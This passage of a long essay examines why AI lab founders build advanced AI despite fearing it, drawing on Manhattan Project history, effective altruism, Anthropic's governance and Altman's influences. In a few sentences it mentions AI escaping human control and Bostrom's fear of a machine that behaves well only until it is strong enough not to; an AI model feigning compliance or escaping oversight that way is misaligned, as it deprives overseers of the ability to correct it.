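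The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939 but mistaken from 1942 onwards, and the scientists kept working for years without knowing this. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led an Allied mission to investigate the German programme, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a weapon. When Goudsmit told an American officer how wonderful it was that they wouldn't have to use their own bomb, the officer replied that if America had such a weapon, it would use it.

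The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany but continued after Germany was no longer a rival. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos on grounds of conscience when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Nearly everyone else carried on, and work sped up after Germany surrendered. Richard Feynman, whose biography Hassabis read as a teenager, said later that he had joined because of the Germans and never thought to reconsider when they were beaten.

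Building the bomb first didn't keep it in careful hands either. The scientists built it, but politicians and generals decided what to do with it. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, a close copy of the American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on from Los Alamos. Without an American bomb to copy, Stalin's scientists would probably have needed longer.

The founders' argument depends on how likely superintelligence is to be built without them. Suppose a careless lab working alone has a 50 per cent chance of building it, and a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it does. The total risk is 20 per cent. Then a careful lab joins, whose chance of causing a disaster if it succeeds is 20 per cent. Competition makes it certain that one of them will succeed, and each is equally likely to be first. The total risk rises to 30 per cent, even though the new lab is twice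 as safe. But if the careless lab was certain to succeed anyway, the risk falls from 40 per cent to 30. In this example, the careful lab reduces the risk only if the careless lab had more than a 75 per cent chance of succeeding alone.

Founders therefore need good evidence about their rivals and need to keep checking it. The physicists of 1939 had a better excuse for lacking such evidence than Altman did, because they were guessing about an enemy state in wartime, while he could have called DeepMind.

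### Hassabis's single lab

Hassabis took a different lesson from the Manhattan Project. Mallaby describes his idea for a secluded lab, partly inspired by *Ender's Game*, where the world's best AI researchers would work as a single team only on safe superintelligence. The lab would be a singleton, with scientists in charge at least at first. With no rivals, the team could slow down as it got close to superintelligence and check its work.

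The plan had an obvious weakness. Groves could keep his scientists behind a fence and buy up most of the Western world's uranium, but Hassabis couldn't stop a researcher from taking a better offer or an investor from funding a competitor. Even the Manhattan Project relied on more than one secluded team. Los Alamos designed the bombs, while huge plants in Tennessee and Washington state made the material for them.

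DeepMind also needed computers, and its founders sold it to Google in January 2014 largely for that reason. Hassabis believed Google's promise of computing power and doubted that Musk could raise enough money for the rival bid. The founders asked for unusual conditions: the lab would stay in London, Google would not use the lab's technology for weapons or surveillance, and an ethics and safety board would oversee it.

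The board met once, at SpaceX in August 2015. Two of the guests, Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, then helped to fund OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt they had listened to DeepMind's plans and used them to double-cross him. That account can't be complete, since Musk was already planning OpenAI by the time of the meeting. Mallaby says that for people who believed in having one careful team build AI, the founding of OpenAI was like the biblical Fall, with a serpent in the garden.

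### Project Mario

Once a single team was no longer possible, DeepMind's founders concentrated on who would control their own team. In 2015 Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet. The change seemed to offer DeepMind a way to become a separate company again, and negotiations lasted for years under the code name Project Mario.

The central proposal was a "3-3-3" board, with three directors from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. A majority required five votes, so neither side could outvote the other without at least two independents. The board would have given DeepMind's founders a check on Google and ended Google's control of a lab it owned and paid for.

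Hassabis and Suleyman planned to strengthen their position by raising $5 billion from outside investors, so that they could leave if Google refused. Hoffman pledged $1 billion despite his role in OpenAI. The threat was limited because $5 billion would have lasted about five years at Google's average rate of spending on DeepMind's research, and the costs were rising. Google also owned DeepMind's programs and much of the hardware they ran on, so the founders could really only threaten to take the staff.

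Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, regarded AI as central to the company's business and had little reason to let DeepMind go. In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over and that it would stay inside Google without a separate legal structure. Two years later, after the success of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined team to compete with OpenAI.

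In February 2025 Google also dropped its public commitment not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement.

Project Mario is good evidence that Hassabis and Suleyman meant what they said about control, because they spent years on it at some risk to their relations with their employer. It turned out much like the physicists' efforts in 1945. In both cases somebody else had paid for the work, so the people doing it could ask for a say in how it was used but couldn't insist on one.

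### "Technically sweet"

Scientists build dangerous things out of technical interest as well as fear of a rival. In 1954, at the government hearing that ended with the loss of his security clearance, Oppenheimer was asked why he had stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb. He said the early designs made little technical sense, but the 1951 design was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue with it. When scientists see something like that, he said, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

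Geoffrey Hinton, who taught Sutskever, borrowed the word "sweet" in 2015. In his *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian describes Hinton telling Bostrom at a meeting in London that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

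This is unusually good evidence of Hinton's motive, because it reflects badly on him and he said it to someone likely to disapprove. He kept using Oppenheimer's line for years when people asked how he could work on something dangerous. He had stopped by May 2023, when he left Google to speak freely about the risks. He told the *New York Times* then that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

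If curiosity was the real motive, the argument about rivals is partly a rationalisation. A person who badly wants to build something will tend to find that argument convincing, whether or not it is right. Hinton was a researcher rather than a lab founder, and the founders have usually given nobler reasons.

Altman prefers a different Oppenheimer line. In 2019 he paraphrased it to a *New York Times* reporter as "technology happens because it is possible", and mentioned that he and Oppenheimer have the same birthday. Oppenheimer had said that people find the deep things in science because it was possible to find them, a remark that Rhodes quotes at the start of his book. Altman's version turns this remark about scientific discovery into a claim that no one decides what to build. But building the bomb took an industry, while two chemists discovered fission with a bench of equipment. When *Oppenheimer*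 came out in 2023, Altman complained that it would not inspire children to become physicists. He was right, though that was not really the film's purpose.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Some critics would drop the analogy altogether. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. The two technologies certainly differ greatly. A bomb has no goals, so in 1945 it mattered a great deal who had one. A superintelligence that nobody knows how to align may be almost as dangerous to its makers as to their enemies, which would make winning the race much less valuable. Bombs also need rare materials that inspectors can look for, whereas anyone with a copy of an AI model and enough computers can run it. Finally, atomic bombs are not sold to the public, while AI labs earn money from each step towards the technology they fear, which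 makes stopping harder.

A defender of the comparison can accept all this and still learn from how the scientists behaved. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Rhodes's book for the reasons they kept going and found them "eerily similar" to those that AI developers give now. He concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody is extremely likely to build it. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a single case, in which one country built the bomb and another with similar knowledge gave up. He also points out that the bomb has plausibly made another world war less likely, so building it may have done some good.

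Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility. Szilard's life partly supports this. A letter he prepared in 1939 reached the president, but his 1945 petition didn't. Scientists seem to have the most influence before a project gets large funding, so the best time for an AI founder to use it was probably before starting the lab.

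Talk of doomsday can also be profitable. *Strange Stability* (2026), an essay on scientific myths of the nuclear age, treats any argument between experts over the science of AI as partly a fight over money and influence. Its author suspects that the luminaries who tell frightening stories about AI may want something like the military-industrial complex, with its job security, but admits that independent critics of AI are making a financial argument too. The suspicion is fair, but it can't settle whether the danger is real, since the physicists who warned about the bomb were right even though they got large budgets out of it.

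The venture capital firm a16z turned the comparison against Anthropic in March 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The firm told a story, meant to strike readers as intolerable, in which Oppenheimer works for McBombalds, a private company that has invented the atomic bomb. McBombalds will demonstrate the bomb to Japanese observers somewhere uninhabited, but it won't let the government use it for every lawful purpose. It will ship a bomb only with a switch that disarms it over cities, and it keeps its own arsenal.

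The firm has invested in Anthropic's competitors, including xAI and Safe Superintelligence, but the objection is still serious because nobody elected Amodei. In June 1945, several of Szilard's colleagues in Chicago proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place, and the government turned them down. McBombalds, in the story, is roughly what those scientists would have been if they had had the power to insist. Amodei seems to feel the difficulty himself. He told Bloomberg that governments had built or started every earlier technology this powerful, and that leaving AI to private companies was "a dangerous and unstable situation". He said he was scared of either companies or the government having it.

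## Effective altruism and Anthropic

Anthropic has closer ties to effective altruism (EA) than any other leading lab does. Its founders knew the movement's leaders, hired many of its members and took early money from its donors. Effective altruists can reason that a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth more than saving a million people from malaria, which helps explain why some of them left other careers to work on AI.

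### Expected value and neglected problems

To find the *expected value* of an action, you multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the answers. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people has an expected value of 5 lives, so by this measure it beats saving 4 people for certain.

*Gods and Demons*, a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), describes an early use of the idea. In 2013 William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, compared a graduate who works for a charity with one who gets rich and gives the money away. He assumed that the donor could pay for two workers at charities ten times as cost-effective as the one the donor would otherwise have joined, and that half of what the charity worker achieved would have happened anyway. The donor then does 2 × 10 = 20 units of good and the charity worker half a unit, so the donor does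 forty times as much.

The numbers are arbitrary, as Hao says. The more lasting idea is that people should count only the difference they make. AI founders rely on it when they argue that somebody else would build the technology anyway.

Effective altruists choose between problems by asking about their scale, how tractable they are and how neglected they are. The answers multiply together:

good done per extra dollar = good done per 1% of the problem solved × % solved per 1% more spending × % more spending per extra dollar

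The last term measures neglect. An extra $1 million raises spending by 10 per cent on a problem that already receives $10 million a year, but by only 0.01 per cent on one that receives $10 billion. If the two problems are equal in scale and tractability, the money does a thousand times as much good on the neglected one.

In a 2018 talk, MacAskill said that he and others had settled on global health, factory farming and existential risks. Hao lists rogue AI among the existential risks. AI safety was a very neglected problem at the time. By the estimates Hao cites, funding for EA-backed AI safety research passed $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years.

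### Bostrom's sum

*Longtermism* is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Bostrom gave the best-known calculation for it in a 2013 paper. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each of whom lives for about a century. That makes 10^9 × 10^9 / 100 = 10^16 future lives. Now suppose somebody cuts the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10^−8. The expected gain is:

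10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

That is 100 million lives, a hundred times as many as a donor who saves a million people.

The main objection to such expected-value calculations is that a large enough prize can justify almost any project, however unlikely to succeed. Bostrom had made this point himself in 2009, in a story about a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger offers the philosopher Pascal an enormous reward tomorrow in return for his wallet today. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the offer until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. Nobody can tell a millionth of a percentage point from zero, so a longtermist's preferred project may be no better than the mugger's offer.

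Longtermists usually reply that the risk from AI isn't tiny. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another founder of the movement, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at one in ten. At that level of risk, the argument hardly depends on future lives, since even a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

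This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show whether starting an AI lab would help. Suppose a new lab will change the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, and its founders think there is a 51 per cent chance that it will lower the risk rather than raise it. With Bostrom's figures, they can expect to save 2 million lives. If the true chance is 49 per cent, they can expect to lose 2 million. Nobody could justify choosing 51 per cent over 49, and the large numbers make the lab look far more important without making it clearer whether it does good.

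### GiveWell, Karnofsky and the grant to OpenAI

Dario Amodei became interested in effective altruism before the movement had a name. Holden Karnofsky left a hedge fund and started GiveWell in 2007 to find the charities that did the most good with a donation. Daniela Amodei said on a podcast that her brother Dario was "a very early GiveWell fan" in 2007 or 2008. He wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog and was the 43rd person to sign Giving What We Can's pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities.

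At that time GiveWell mostly looked for charities that fought disease and poverty. Amodei's interest in GiveWell shows that he cared about doing good efficiently. He probably didn't learn about superintelligence there, and he had already read Kurzweil. His sister's first job was in global health.

Karnofsky became concerned about AI later, and he documented the change unusually clearly. In 2012 he published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute and declined to recommend it to donors. In 2016 he wrote that he had changed his mind about the danger from AI. By then he was helping the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away most of their fortune through Open Philanthropy, a partnership between their foundation and GiveWell.

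In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from working closely with OpenAI rather than from the money. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Tallinn had invested in DeepMind for much the same reason, but his 1 per cent stake offered less influence than a board seat.

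### The split from OpenAI

The Amodeis left OpenAI in December 2020 with Jack Clark, Chris Olah and others, and started Anthropic. Its seven co-founders also include Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, who had all worked on the scaling laws or GPT-3, so they didn't object to building powerful models.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites former employees who said the group thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also said that Altman and Dario Amodei had clashed personally. According to *Gods and Demons*, Amodei thought that Altman had not been open about OpenAI's deal with Microsoft and that Altman told people whatever would get them to agree.

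Amodei led the work on GPT-3 but didn't decide when OpenAI released its models or how it presented itself. Clark told Big Technology that they spent half their time trying to persuade colleagues of their views. Some of those colleagues suspected Amodei of using safety to take over the company. Amodei said that a company's leaders "have to be trustworthy people", and that working for someone dishonest means "contributing to something bad".

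Daniela Amodei gave a gentler account in a separate Stanford conversation, also introduced by McDowell (2026). She said the founders were running towards something rather than away from something, and that they wanted a company that put safety and responsibility first. She didn't mention EA, and she named Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of how the First World War began, as her favourite book.

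These accounts are more compatible than they seem. To people who think their company's product could kill everyone, a chief executive who isn't fully honest is a safety problem, not just the annoyance he would be at most companies. EA reasoning probably made the founders' distrust of Altman feel more urgent, but people also leave ordinary companies because they dislike the boss.

Dario Amodei also had a reason to want AI soon. His father died in 2006 of a rare illness that killed about half its patients, and within four years a new treatment was curing 95 per cent of them. He told Big Technology that he gets "really angry" when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down.

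### Early money

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who isn't known as an effective altruist. Schmidt told Big Technology that he had essentially no data and invested in Amodei as a person, expecting "a very interesting research lab".

Anthropic raised another $580 million in April 2022, mostly from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By his own account, he had meant to become an academic until MacAskill persuaded him over lunch to get rich and give the money away. FTX reportedly paid $500 million for 13.56 per cent of Anthropic. Amodei says he saw enough red flags to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares. FTX collapsed that November, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

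These two rounds brought in about $700 million. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's IPO filing. The early rounds were about half a per cent of that total, but they paid for the first models, before Amazon and Google invested billions. The movement also supplied people. Nolan writes that most early employees came from the AI safety community and many from EA. Hao describes online forums where effective altruists urged one another to take jobs at the labs and steer them from inside.

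### The 80 per cent pledge and the "outdated term"

All of Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and employees have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company is matching, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026). The founders have pledged a larger share than Giving What We Can asks of its members, though a founder with $10 billion would still have $2 billion left.

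Amodei justifies the pledge without mentioning EA. In a passage quoted in the blog post *soup of numbers and operations*, he compares today's rich unfavourably with Rockefeller and Carnegie, who felt they owed society something. He thinks the leaders of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power".

The founders have publicly kept their distance from the movement. When *Wired* asked Daniela Amodei about it in 2025, she said, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism," and called it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee who was once married to MacAskill, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that EA was "not a theme of the organization".

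Daniela Amodei's answer is hard to take at face value. She is married to Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025. Their 2017 wedding page said they were both excited about EA and asked guests to give to GiveWell's recommended charities. She may well have stopped identifying with the movement, as many people in technology did after FTX collapsed. But the company's list of values begins with a promise to "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", which is close to a definition of longtermism. One employee has called Anthropic far more "EA-flavored" than almost any other large company, though far less so than an actual EA organisation.

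### The Claude that Anthropic didn't release

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and quickly gained a very large audience. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. That month, the company wrote that it had chosen to use the first version for safety research rather than release it, because it wanted to be careful about demonstrating what the most advanced systems could do.

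This is probably the best evidence that the founders' fears changed what they did, because the delay may have lost them the lead in a huge market. There may have been other reasons for the delay. Anthropic was a small research company that had never run a product for millions of people, and it explained the delay after ChatGPT had made it look expensive. In 2026 Anthropic made a similar choice with far more to lose. Daniela Amodei told the Stanford audience that the company had declined to release its Mythos-class model to all its customers, although they wanted it, because it could help people carry out cyberattacks.

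The delay in 2022 also shows how little one lab can do to prevent a race by holding back, since ChatGPT started one a few months later.

### The directors who dismissed Altman

Helen Toner, a director of OpenAI, praised Anthropic for that delay in an October 2023 paper she wrote with two colleagues at Georgetown University. They contrasted the delay with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have provoked. Altman was angry, and Toner later said he told other directors untrue things to try to get her off the board.

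On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Helen Toner, a board member, had worked at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year Holden Karnofsky left it. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur also on the board, had been a director of Effective Ventures, a charity that ran several EA projects. Many people concluded that effective altruists had staged a coup.

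The votes don't support this very well. The board had six members, and Altman and Brockman were not going to vote against Altman, so the other four all had to agree. Two of them, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo of Quora, had no known ties to EA.

Sutskever seems to have done the most to build the case against Altman. He testified in 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo in which he accused him of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had misinformed them about the company's safety processes.

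Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days after the dismissal, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than worries about product safety or the pace of development. That finding isn't decisive, because OpenAI's new board had hired the firm and had reason to reassure customers. Safety and trust were also hard to separate, because directors can't supervise safety if the chief executive misleads them.

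The strongest sign of an EA motive came after Altman's dismissal, when the directors asked Dario Amodei about replacing him and merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined. Sutskever testified that Toner was the most supportive of the merger, which she disputes. According to press reports, she also told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. A longtermist might well agree, but so might anyone who read OpenAI's charter literally, since it put humanity ahead of the company.

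Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, so they had a financial motive as well as loyalty. Altman was back within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

### Who controls Anthropic

Two months before the crisis, Anthropic had announced its own way of keeping investors from overriding its mission. It was already a *public benefit corporation*, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The new Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in the company, would gradually gain the right to choose a majority of its directors. The five original trustees included Christiano, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, and the heads of two global health charities with links to GiveWell.

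OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't make anyone work for the company afterwards. Anthropic's trustees have less legal power. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders hold a special class of share that lets them largely run the company indefinitely, and together with the employees they can overrule the Trust. The Trust takes over only when enough founders have left. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not a body for AI safety.

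This arrangement is hard to reconcile with Amodei's remark about giving away power. It protects the founders from shareholders who might want them to spend less on safety. But the founders left OpenAI because they didn't trust its leader, and nobody outside Anthropic can remove them if they become careless themselves.

### A promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, drawing on work by a group that Christiano had founded to test AI models for dangerous abilities. It works roughly like the safety levels for laboratories that handle viruses:

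1. The company defines abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon.
2. It sets out the safeguards that a model with those abilities would need.
3. It tests its models regularly as they improve.
4. If a model has the abilities and the safeguards aren't ready, the company stops until they are.

People can accept the policy's test without agreeing on how likely a disaster is, whether they put the risk at one in ten or one in a million. The original version also bound Anthropic regardless of what its rivals did.

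On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might be less safe. Anthropic said it had hoped the industry would agree on the risks by then, but the industry had not.

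The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already knew that a rival might not wait. A promise to pause matters only if the company keeps it when pausing would put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic dropped the promise when AI was improving very quickly and a pause would have set it back far more than before. Perhaps it had learned that others wouldn't follow, but outsiders can't easily tell whether that was the reason or whether it had made the promise while it was easy to keep and dropped it when it became hard.

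### "The Adolescence of Technology"

Amodei had laid the ground a month earlier in "The Adolescence of Technology". The title comes from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says what she would ask an alien civilisation: how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei discusses five dangers:

- AI systems with goals of their own
- individuals or small groups who use AI to kill on a large scale
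- governments or companies that use it to seize power
- mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth
- side effects of very rapid change that nobody has foreseen

He expected AI as capable as people at everything within two years.

The essay draws less on Bostrom than its subject suggests. Amodei rejects the argument that a powerful AI is bound to seek power because power helps with nearly any goal. He thinks it wrongly assumes a machine with one narrow aim, whereas real models pick up a mix of human-like motives from human writing. One of his worries is that models learn from science-fiction stories in which AIs rebel. He also makes his case without any calculations about future lives.

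Like Altman in 2015, he thinks others would build the technology if his company refused, and that if every democracy stopped, the dictatorships would continue. He would rather slow China down by denying it advanced chips, and use the time to be more careful. His January essay is consistent with the February policy change, since someone who held these views had little reason to keep the 2023 promise to pause alone.

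Kahn describes the essay as both a sincere warning and a "novella-length marketing message", because Anthropic already sells many of the remedies Amodei recommends. Daniela Amodei told the Stanford audience that safety and revenue had until recently been entirely aligned, since businesses don't want unpredictable models. Most of Anthropic's safety work is therefore weak evidence of its founders' motives, and the decisions that lost it customers are better evidence.

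### "Not a safe AI company"

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They say the company warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it.

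The signers include Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author; Douglas Hofstadter, whose book inspired Hassabis; and Geoff Ralston, Altman's former colleague at Y Combinator. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed. Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that these people rarely agree about AI. Their shared dislike of one company having so much power doesn't show that they agree on how dangerous its models are. A few run or helped found other AI companies.

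The charge that Anthropic is racing is well supported. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company tells investors it will otherwise lose to its rivals. The prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but he thinks it plays down the danger.

The evidence on lobbying is more mixed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken safety laws in California, New York and the European Union. In California in 2024, Anthropic did ask legislators to remove penalties that would apply before any harm occurred. After they amended the bill, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

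Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic has the strongest reputation for caution of any lab, but the danger a lab adds also depends on how likely it is to build superintelligence first. For example, a careful lab with a 50 per cent chance of being first and a 10 per cent chance of then causing a disaster would add 5 percentage points of risk, while a reckless lab with a 10 per cent chance of being first and a 30 per cent chance of then causing a disaster would add 3.

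Mowshowitz, who has praised and criticised Anthropic for years, wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. He thinks Anthropic looks good to people who believe its methods can solve the safety problem with enough care and skill, but that the situation at every lab looks grim to those who think the problem is much harder.

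Later that month, a spokesperson gave Nolan Anthropic's general defence, that it has tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can succeed and making rivals compete to be safe. There is some evidence for this. Within eight months of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both published similar policies. By late July 2026, 1,134 people, most of them from the leading labs, had signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and 533 of them worked at Anthropic, including Amodei. But according to Mowshowitz, the prospectus commits Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and to the other measures only if the rest of the industry adopts them too.

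## Founders who drew on other ideas

Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022, while OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In 2015 Altman had wanted regulators and safeguards in place before anyone built superhuman machines, so Bostrom's book can't explain why Altman moved so fast. He also admired the physicist David Deutsch and learned about companies from the investors Paul Graham and Peter Thiel, and all three gave him reasons to hurry. Founders at Meta, Microsoft and two Chinese labs seem to have taken less from the AI-risk literature, which argues that advanced AI could escape human control.

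### Deutsch's optimism

Deutsch helped invent the theory of quantum computing. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that any physical change is either forbidden by a law of nature or achievable by someone who knows how. For example, no spaceship can outrun light, but no law of physics prevents people from curing cancer, so they only need to learn how.

People reduce their ignorance by finding good explanations, which Deutsch defines as ones that are hard to vary. The ancient Greeks said winter came because the goddess Persephone spent part of each year in the underworld, but a different goddess with a different grievance would have explained it just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains winter, but nobody can change the details without ruining the explanation, which also correctly implies that Australia has summer in December. Deutsch thinks that people who keep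 criticising and replacing their explanations can go on learning forever. Each solution brings new problems, but he believes none will ever be "an impassable barrier", as quoted in Made You Think (2018), a podcast about books. He suggests carving "Problems are inevitable" and "Problems are soluble" in stone.

When Deutsch calls problems "soluble", he means that solutions exist, not that people will find them in time. He thinks past civilisations died because they didn't know enough to save themselves. He distrusts the precautionary principle, the rule that people should avoid anything not known to be safe, because a society that stops learning isn't safe either and will still face the next plague or asteroid.

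This is hard to apply to superintelligence because people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. Deutsch would reply that no machine could be as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. A computer can run any program given enough time and memory, and he thinks the human mind is similarly universal. On this view, a machine might think faster than people but couldn't understand anything that was in principle beyond them. Even if he is right, a machine that did a century's thinking in a week could be a dangerous opponent.

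AI Fire, a newsletter, lists the book among Altman's recommendations. Better evidence comes from a public event in Berlin in September 2025, where Altman talked to Deutsch by video. Deutsch didn't consider ChatGPT generally intelligent, however well it could talk. Altman asked whether he would change his mind if a future model worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch said he would. Altman takes the book seriously, but it isn't clear when he first read it. It came out early enough to have influenced the founding of OpenAI, though his 2015 essays sound much more like Bostrom than Deutsch.

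### Graham and Thiel

Graham's influence on Altman is easier to date. Altman joined the first group of start-ups at Graham's company, Y Combinator, in 2005. In 2008 Graham wrote that if you parachuted Altman onto an island full of cannibals and came back five years later, he would be king. In 2014 Graham chose him to run Y Combinator.

In a 2012 essay called "Startup = Growth", Graham defined a start-up as a company designed to grow fast. He worked out how much a company grows in a year at different weekly rates:

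| Weekly growth | Size after a year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 times |
| 5% | 12.6 times |
| 10% | 142 times |

Graham considered growth of 5 to 7 per cent a week good. At that rate, a founder who spends months perfecting a product gives up a great deal of growth. He also told founders to release a rough version early, because they guess badly about what people want and users soon correct them.

In *Zero to One* (2014), which is also on AI Fire's list, Thiel argues that competition destroys profits, so founders should make something so much better than the alternatives that it has no close rival. The resulting monopoly can plan for the long term. He also thinks that technological progress outside computing has been slow since the 1970s. Altman expressed a similar worry in a 2013 blog post, arguing that democracy works badly without economic growth because voters can then gain only at one another's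 expense. If stagnation is the main danger, delaying a powerful technology does harm.

Altman can't have got his belief in AGI from *Zero to One*, in which Thiel argues that computers won't replace human abilities soon. Thiel had also invested in Altman's fund, so it is hard to separate the influence of Thiel's ideas from that of his friendship and money.

### Releasing early and raising billions

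Under its policy of "iterative deployment", OpenAI releases each system, sees what goes wrong and uses what it learns on the next. In a February 2023 statement, Altman argued that gradual releases give people and governments time to adapt, and that nobody can foresee every problem from inside a laboratory. This approach combines Graham's advice about early versions with something very like Deutsch's account of how knowledge grows.

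The policy works well for mistakes that people notice and survive. When a chatbot invents a legal case, somebody usually finds out and the company can try to fix it. The policy works much less well if, as Bostrom feared, a machine behaves only until it is strong enough not to, because each successful release would then make people more confident for no good reason. Altman replies that many small steps are safer than one large jump. That is probably true, but each release also shows rivals what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry.

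Rivalry may explain the timing of ChatGPT's release better than any of these books. In February 2023 Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* that OpenAI's executives had feared another company would release a chatbot first, and that staff had prepared ChatGPT in a few weeks. Releasing it quickly was consistent with Graham's ideas, but executives who had never heard of him might have done the same.

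Graham and Thiel made Altman unusually good at raising money, but OpenAI would have needed it anyway because large models are expensive to train. When OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. That May, Altman told an audience that OpenAI had no idea how it would make a profit, and that it planned to build a generally intelligent system and ask it. Investors who shared Thiel's view that a few enormous successes pay for everything else could accept that answer. In March 2025, OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round.

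### LeCun and the debate about children

Yann LeCun, who set up Facebook's AI lab in 2013, says his interest in learning machines began with a book about how children learn. On Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*, he said he came across the book as an electrical engineering student. It was the transcript of a 1975 debate between the linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget at Royaumont Abbey, near Paris. Chomsky argued that children are born with mental structures specific to language, while Piaget thought they build language from more general abilities they develop by acting on the world.

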